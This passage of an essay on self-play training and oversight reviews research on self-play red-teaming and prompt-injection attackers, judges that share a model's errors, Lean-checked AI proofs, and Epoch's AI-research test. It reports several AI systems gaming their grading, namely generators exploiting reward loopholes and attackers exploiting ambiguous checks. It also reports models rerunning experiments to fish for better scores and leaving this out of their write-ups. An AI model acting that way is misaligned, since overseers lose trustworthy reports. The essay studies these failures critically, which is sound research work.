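These experiments did not train a model, so they don't show what self-play would do. But many self-play systems train on whatever the checker accepts, and some show the model its earlier work as examples. A cheat that got past the checker could then influence later rounds as training data or as an example. Vaid considers it an open problem whether this would cause lasting misbehaviour.

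### Attackers and defenders

Self-play can also improve a model's conduct if the reward measures conduct. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied self-play to *red-teaming*, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. One model played both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrote harmful requests to look harmless and innocent ones to look suspicious, and the defender replied. A separate model judged whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the defender had refused.

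The attacker could win by getting a harmful reply or by getting the defender to refuse an innocent request. Without the innocent requests, the defender could have won every game by refusing everything.

Liu and colleagues prove that if such a game reaches equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every prompt. They assume that a plain refusal scores zero and an unsafe reply scores below zero. If some prompt led to an unsafe reply, the attacker would use it and the defender would do better by refusing, so the game would not be at equilibrium. However, "safe" here means safe according to the judge, and real training is not guaranteed to reach equilibrium.

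The table shows results for five models, the last of which is a version of Llama with its safety training removed. The attacks come from a standard safety benchmark. The last column shows how often an evaluator preferred the model's answers to GPT-4o's on ordinary requests:

| Starting model | Successful attacks | Suspicious-looking innocent requests answered | Win rate against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
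| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 26.5% → 17.8% | 99.2% → 96.6% | 21.1% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 27.8% → 16.1% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 33.4% → 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 13.1% → 6.4% | 99.2% → 96.9% | 36.9% → 38.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 25.9% → 14.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% | 24.7% → 21.4% |
| Llama 3.1, safety removed | 65.4% → 22.1% | 99.2% → 80.6% | 19.7% → 16.3% |

The gains don't seem to come from fooling one judge. Attack success also fell in tests with other judges, and replacing the judge used in training with a newer one improved most of the safety scores. But an automated attacker that planned over several turns of conversation still succeeded against the three Qwen models 62–80% of the time, down from 76–88%.

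Liu and colleagues found that training against a changing attacker worked better than training on a fixed set of attacks, though it took 44–48% longer before they added any other training. Training both sides also kept the attacks varied. No tactic made up more than 30% of them, whereas 86% used the same tactic when only the attacker learned.

Self-play training can worsen qualities that the reward doesn't measure. When Liu and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model only on the game, its win rate against GPT-4o fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. The reward covered safety and refusals but not the quality of answers. They corrected this by also training the model to imitate answers it had given before self-play. The decline wasn't specific to self-play, since training on fixed attacks caused a similar one. The private reasoning that the model wrote before each reply may have contributed,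 because a version without it kept its win rate.

OpenAI has tried the idea on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker to carry out *prompt injection*, which usually means hiding instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The attacker earned reward if the defender followed the instructions, and the defender earned reward for ignoring them and finishing its original task. The run used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

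With a single defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks, so Wallace and colleagues used many defenders with different weaknesses. In smaller controlled experiments, defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust on held-out tests than those trained against a fixed one. But the attackers also learned to exploit the grading by finding ambiguous requests for which an automatic check would mark a sensible reply as a failure, much as the hide-and-seek agents found flaws in their simulator.

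OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on some of the attacks. On stronger attacks and kinds of task that it hadn't trained on, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attempts. When GPT-Red attacked it directly in scenarios from a public competition, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. That test was fairly easy because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. KataGo's defences also worked well against familiar attackers but failed against new ones. More reassuringly, GPT-5.6 resisted all the attacks that people had written for the competition. Wallace and colleagues still consider the problem far from solved, and GPT-Red has had less training on images, long conversations and attempts to get disallowed content.

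### Training a detector of false claims

Another way to use self-play for safety is to train the tools that check a model's work. In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to spot *hallucinations*, defined as claims that a given document contradicts or doesn't support. A generator built from the same base model wrote such claims. Its reward rose with the share of them that the detector missed, but was zero if the detector missed them every time.

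The first version of this reward had a loophole. The system labelled everything the generator wrote as a hallucination, so the generator could earn reward by writing true claims. When the detector correctly found nothing wrong with them, the system counted this as a mistake. The generator's average reward reached 1.0, but the researchers found no real hallucinations in the ten outputs they checked by hand.

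They fixed this by rewarding the generator only if its claim left out the known correct answer or mentioned a name or other entity that appeared in neither the question nor the document. The generator then earned reward by refusing or writing something meaningless, so they added a penalty for that. With these rules in place, nine of ten sampled outputs were real hallucinations.

Over three rounds of self-play, a 7-billion-parameter hallucination detector's F1 score on a standard test rose from 70.1 to 74.3, about level with GPT-4o at 74.5. F1 combines how many hallucinations a detector catches with how often its alarms are right. In a separate experiment on a broader collection of tests, a smaller detector's score rose from 82.5 to 83.8 and then 84.4. When the generator it trained against stayed fixed, the detector reached 83.3 in the first round but fell to 73.6 in the second, despite the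 same amount of training. Training against a generator that keeps improving therefore seems to matter here.

The paper describes this as improvement without external supervision, but people had labelled the examples used to prepare the detector for self-play. The filters also relied on questions with known answers. Such filters would be harder to build for claims about a long report or an unsettled scientific question.

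### When the judge is a copy of the model

A judge can share a model's mistakes even if nobody has trained either of them to cooperate. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much this matters. They started from an older measure of how often two models are right or wrong on the same questions, beyond what one would expect from their accuracy:

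$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would match on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually match on 94%, $\kappa$ is about 0.67. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for which wrong answers the models prefer and how confident they are.

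In one study, nine models judged the answers of 39 others to difficult questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. The effect was usually smaller for larger judges. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

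Self-play often uses copies of one model, so errors shared by the solver and the judge could matter a great deal. Suppose each gets 20% of questions wrong, and the judge approves a wrong answer only when it gets that question wrong too. The judge then approves wrong answers to 4% of the questions if their errors are independent, but to 20% if they get the same questions wrong. Goel and colleagues report that errors become more alike as models become more capable, so using a different company's model as the judge may help less over time.

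Unlike shared errors, collusion requires the roles to have a reason to help each other. They have none in a zero-sum game, but in Kuba and colleagues' language self-play, a frozen copy of the starting model gave the Challenger and the Solver the same quality score, so both would gain from anything the copy overrated. Goel and colleagues studied only how existing models judge each other, so their results don't show whether copies would learn to exploit such overrating during training.

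Clear criteria can make judges harder to fool. Yu and colleagues tested nine models on 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or tone might mislead a judge. The models' average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54% without written criteria and from 64% to 84% with them. However, the examples were deliberately difficult, and they did not train a model to exploit judges that had the criteria.

### Conditions that might keep a system aligned

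Researchers have suggested several safeguards, but they have mostly tested them on narrow measures:

| Condition | Status | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| The grader covers what matters | Partly tested | Using all the tests made wrong programs less misleading. This doesn't help with goals that people can't turn into tests. |
| The grader is independent of the policy | Partly tested | Judges favour models that make similar mistakes, but the evidence comes from fixed models and not from long self-play runs. |
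| A filter removes bad tasks | Tested | Filters kept training stable and hallucinations genuine. The experiments didn't measure wider behaviour. |
| Human data anchors the model | Partly tested | Small amounts of human data helped self-play, and imitating its earlier answers preserved a model's general quality. |
| People audit samples | Untested | Reading outputs has revealed obvious loopholes, but the experiments didn't test regular audits as a safeguard. |

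Part of the case for human data is that it adds variety. Yu and colleagues had models write 1,000 requests each and estimated how many distinct kinds there were. Without examples, the most varied model produced about 12 kinds. When the prompts drew on a set of 175 existing instructions, the figure rose to about 29. Training on more varied requests could cover more of a model's behaviour, but Yu and colleagues didn't train a model on these requests to test this.

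Yu and colleagues also propose safeguards against tampering with the training data or the judge. They would record where each piece of data came from, regularly re-score a random sample, and hold back a batch if the scores differed too much. They don't report testing any of these safeguards.

How well audits would work depends on whether auditors can recognise bad outputs. If 1% of a system's outputs are bad and auditors always notice them, about 300 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If auditors approve 48% of bad outputs, as Wen and colleagues' raters did with wrong programs after training, they need about 575 checks for the same chance. That is still practical, but the calculation assumes that each bad output is equally likely to be caught. If training has produced a kind of mistake that no auditor recognises, more checks won't find it.

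## What practice at the leading laboratories shows

The leading AI laboratories disclose little about how they train their models, so we usually can't tell whether their results came from self-play. Among the few exceptions, DeepMind has described how AlphaProof learned from its own attempts at proofs, and OpenAI has said that it trained GPT-5.6 on some of GPT-Red's attacks. But when a laboratory announces that a model has solved a famous problem, outsiders rarely learn how much of the model's ability came from tasks it set itself and how much from problems and text that people wrote.

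We learn more from these results about how people cope with work that nobody has checked line by line. Mathematicians already face this with at least some theorems, and supervisors of a system that had become more capable than they are would face it most of the time, however the system was trained.

### The Yang–Mills proof

In October 2026 OpenAI announced computer-checked proofs of two major results: the local smoothing conjecture, which limits how sharply waves can focus, and the existence of pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used this theory for decades without a proof that it was mathematically well defined. Such a proof is half of a Millennium Prize problem.

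OpenAI gave the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof to a committee of five experts chaired by the physicist David Gross. Lausson (2026) reported in *1 147 pages d'une complexité « redoutable »* that the committee wouldn't publish the proof before checking it, although mathematicians had called for its release.

Lean had checked the logic, so the committee concentrated on what the formal statements meant. In early November its members were comparing the formal definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal version with the informal one. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, explain that the hard question for a problem like this is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem that OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish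 that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

So the result held up, but Lean couldn't have detected the problem, because the weaker theorem was also true and its proof valid. A model rewarded for proofs that Lean accepts would have earned the same reward for either theorem. The people who noticed the difference were among the world's leading specialists in the subject, and they needed about a month.

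Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. They took both problems as a reason to hold such material for a short, fixed period before release, but thought the physics community should decide that policy. Until it does, they have stopped delaying publication. On 25 November they released the rest of OpenAI's material and marked each item as unassessed.

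### What Lean leaves for people to check

The same problem affects much simpler theorems. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It says that for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \ge 3$,

$$a^n + b^n \ne c^n.$$

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so $a = b = c = 0$ is a counterexample and the statement is false. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, but rejects any attempted proof of it.

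That mistake does little harm, since anyone who tries to prove the statement will fail. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is worse. Suppose someone accidentally required $n$ to be at least 3 and also at most 2. No such $n$ exists, so the statement would be true whatever its conclusion about $a$, $b$ and $c$, and a prover could get a one-line proof accepted. A self-play system that wrote its own formal versions of theorems and earned reward for proving them would have an incentive to make such mistakes.

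A Lean expert can usually spot such errors quickly in a short statement. But some statements are very long because they need definitions that Lean's main library, which experts have carefully checked, doesn't yet contain. Xena mentions a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of additional code just to state the conjecture, without any proof.

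People also have to check which theorem the code covers. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, fewer than half of which came with any Lean code. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from partway through the paper. A reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code might easily think Lean had checked the whole paper.

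The check can be hard to repeat. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He ran the code in a sandbox because code written by an AI could in principle do anything, including delete his files.

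Lean has also had a soundness bug, an error that could let it accept an invalid proof. If only people used the program, a bug like this might go unnoticed for years, because most mathematicians have no interest in proving false theorems. But a prover trained against Lean for long enough might find one, just as the hide-and-seek agents found flaws in their simulator after hundreds of millions of rounds. Buzzard thinks Lean code contains an important signal, but that people need to test AI-written code before relying on it. In mid-November many of OpenAI's papers hadn't gone through those tests, though he had no reason to think that any would fail.

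Three of the papers that OpenAI released without Lean code had to be retracted because of a sign error, which is the sort of mistake that Lean catches.

### Forty-three million lines of algebra

The company Axiom Math provides the clearest example of people accepting a proof that nobody could read in full. A *group* is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and *finite simple groups* are the building blocks of all finite groups. Their classification lists several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof that the list is complete. It fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

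Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that translated the theorem's proof into Lean in 24 days. The translation is about 43.1 million lines long. Reading it at one line per second, eight hours every day, would take a person about four years.

The agents didn't have to discover the classification, and people gave them a good deal of help. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors and includes the initial blueprint given to the agents. The work still exposed many small errors in the published proof and 34 departures from it that were more serious. These included a flaw in an argument for a result called the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the formal proof avoids by taking another route. A checker therefore found mistakes that experts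 in the field had missed for decades. This is about the strongest evidence available for premise 3, that grades can be reliable without a human answer for every task.

Humans now have much less to check, though nobody seems to have finished checking it. According to Xena, about 5,600 lines contain the definitions that determine the theorem's meaning. Two and a half weeks after the announcement, Buzzard wrote that he hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He considers Axiom's proof the strongest evidence that the statement is correct.

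This reasoning makes sense for a theorem of this form, though it sounds circular. According to the theorem, every finite simple group is on the list. If the definition of one sporadic group mistakenly described another group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. The argument doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad, because adding extra groups to a list can't make it incomplete. It also wouldn't help with Yang–Mills theory, where the formal theorem was too weak, because a theorem can be proved even if it claims less than intended.

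### What a correct proof is for

Mathematicians have also objected to the results for reasons unrelated to whether the proofs are correct. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published in September 2026, contains a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they complain that a solved problem was only ever a proxy for understanding.

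In the past the proxy worked well because solving a famous problem almost always took a new idea, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn it. The declaration argues that AI companies skip much of this process, rushing to announce solutions without isolating the new methods or properly citing earlier work, and leaving the rest to mathematicians. The medallists fear that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could damage the field, which also uses problems to train students.

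Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that these objections "will not age well". He points out that what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, has changed before. The original classification of finite simple groups was already more than any one mathematician could fully understand. He says it might take a community of mathematicians to understand an AI system's work, but that this can be true of human work too.

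Nguyen is right that mathematicians have long relied on proofs they haven't read. But the village he describes needs people who are able and willing to explain those proofs. If AI systems produce hundreds of papers at once, there may be far too few such people. The medallists' point also applies to training more generally. Training with Lean rewards a valid proof whether or not people can learn from it. OpenAI's experiment with helpful and sneaky provers had the same problem when it rewarded only right answers.

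### Research without a checker

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new technique for the later stages of training a language model, a kind of research that matters a lot to the laboratories. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. In SDPO a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes, so the test came close to asking the models to improve their own training.

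Neither method did well. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it also made training much slower. Compared at similar running times, and counting only the part that followed the rules, it achieved 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying techniques Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

Both models nevertheless reported improvements. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. If a useless method's scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, and someone who sees only that run will think the method works. Transcripts show that both models recognised the problem. Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but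 barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol's write-up left them out. Owen and Bye say it's unclear how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

The write-ups also made the methods sound more original than they were. Few statements were outright false, but the write-ups described mechanisms in detail without saying that they had little effect or that someone else had thought of them first. Epoch's researchers therefore had to check everything, which removes much of the benefit of having a model do the research.

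The 15% is limited evidence because the test had a single target, and SDPO was a method that had worked well enough to publish. Many human researchers would also fail to match it with 3,000 GPU-hours and one attempt. But the difficulty went beyond inventing the method. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out later and had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, still didn't fully match its results. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it didn't mention. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and abandoned it after several bad results. Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models a year earlier would have done far worse.

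METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a similar contrast in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a compatible result. Epoch tried six models on its own work tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

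The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. We would expect roughly this shortfall if training works best where a program can grade the work. We would also expect it if open-ended tasks were simply harder or if people graded them more strictly, and these evaluations can't separate the explanations. For instance, METR's staff decided whether an evaluation was useful, and there is no answer key to check their decisions against.

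Models can be weak at open-ended work and still contribute substantially to research. Newsroom America also mentions a heavily redacted METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. Models could do this by writing code and running experiments while people choose the questions. People would then still supply the judgement that, according to premise 5, should eventually carry over from gradable tasks.

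In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society more than progress in capabilities does. The mathematical results fit this view in a small way, since agents wrote the formal classification faster than people have checked its definitions.

### Betting on experience

David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is a direct bet on self-play and learning from experience. He and Sutton had argued that measured outcomes could replace human prejudgement as the main source of reward. Epoch's test suggests that such a system would need to guard against misleading scores in AI research. A benchmark score is a measured outcome, and both models raised it through reruns without improving anything. If that score had been their training reward, training would have reinforced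 the reruns.

Paul Christiano, who proposed iterated amplification as a safer way to train systems beyond human ability, warned in November 2026 that models are learning to game their grading. His worry and Silver's hope could both prove right, because more experience gives a system more chances to discover both useful strategies and flaws in whatever measures success. Epoch caught the reruns because its researchers read the transcripts and knew enough about training to see what was wrong. Supervisors of a much more capable system might miss such a problem even with the transcripts.
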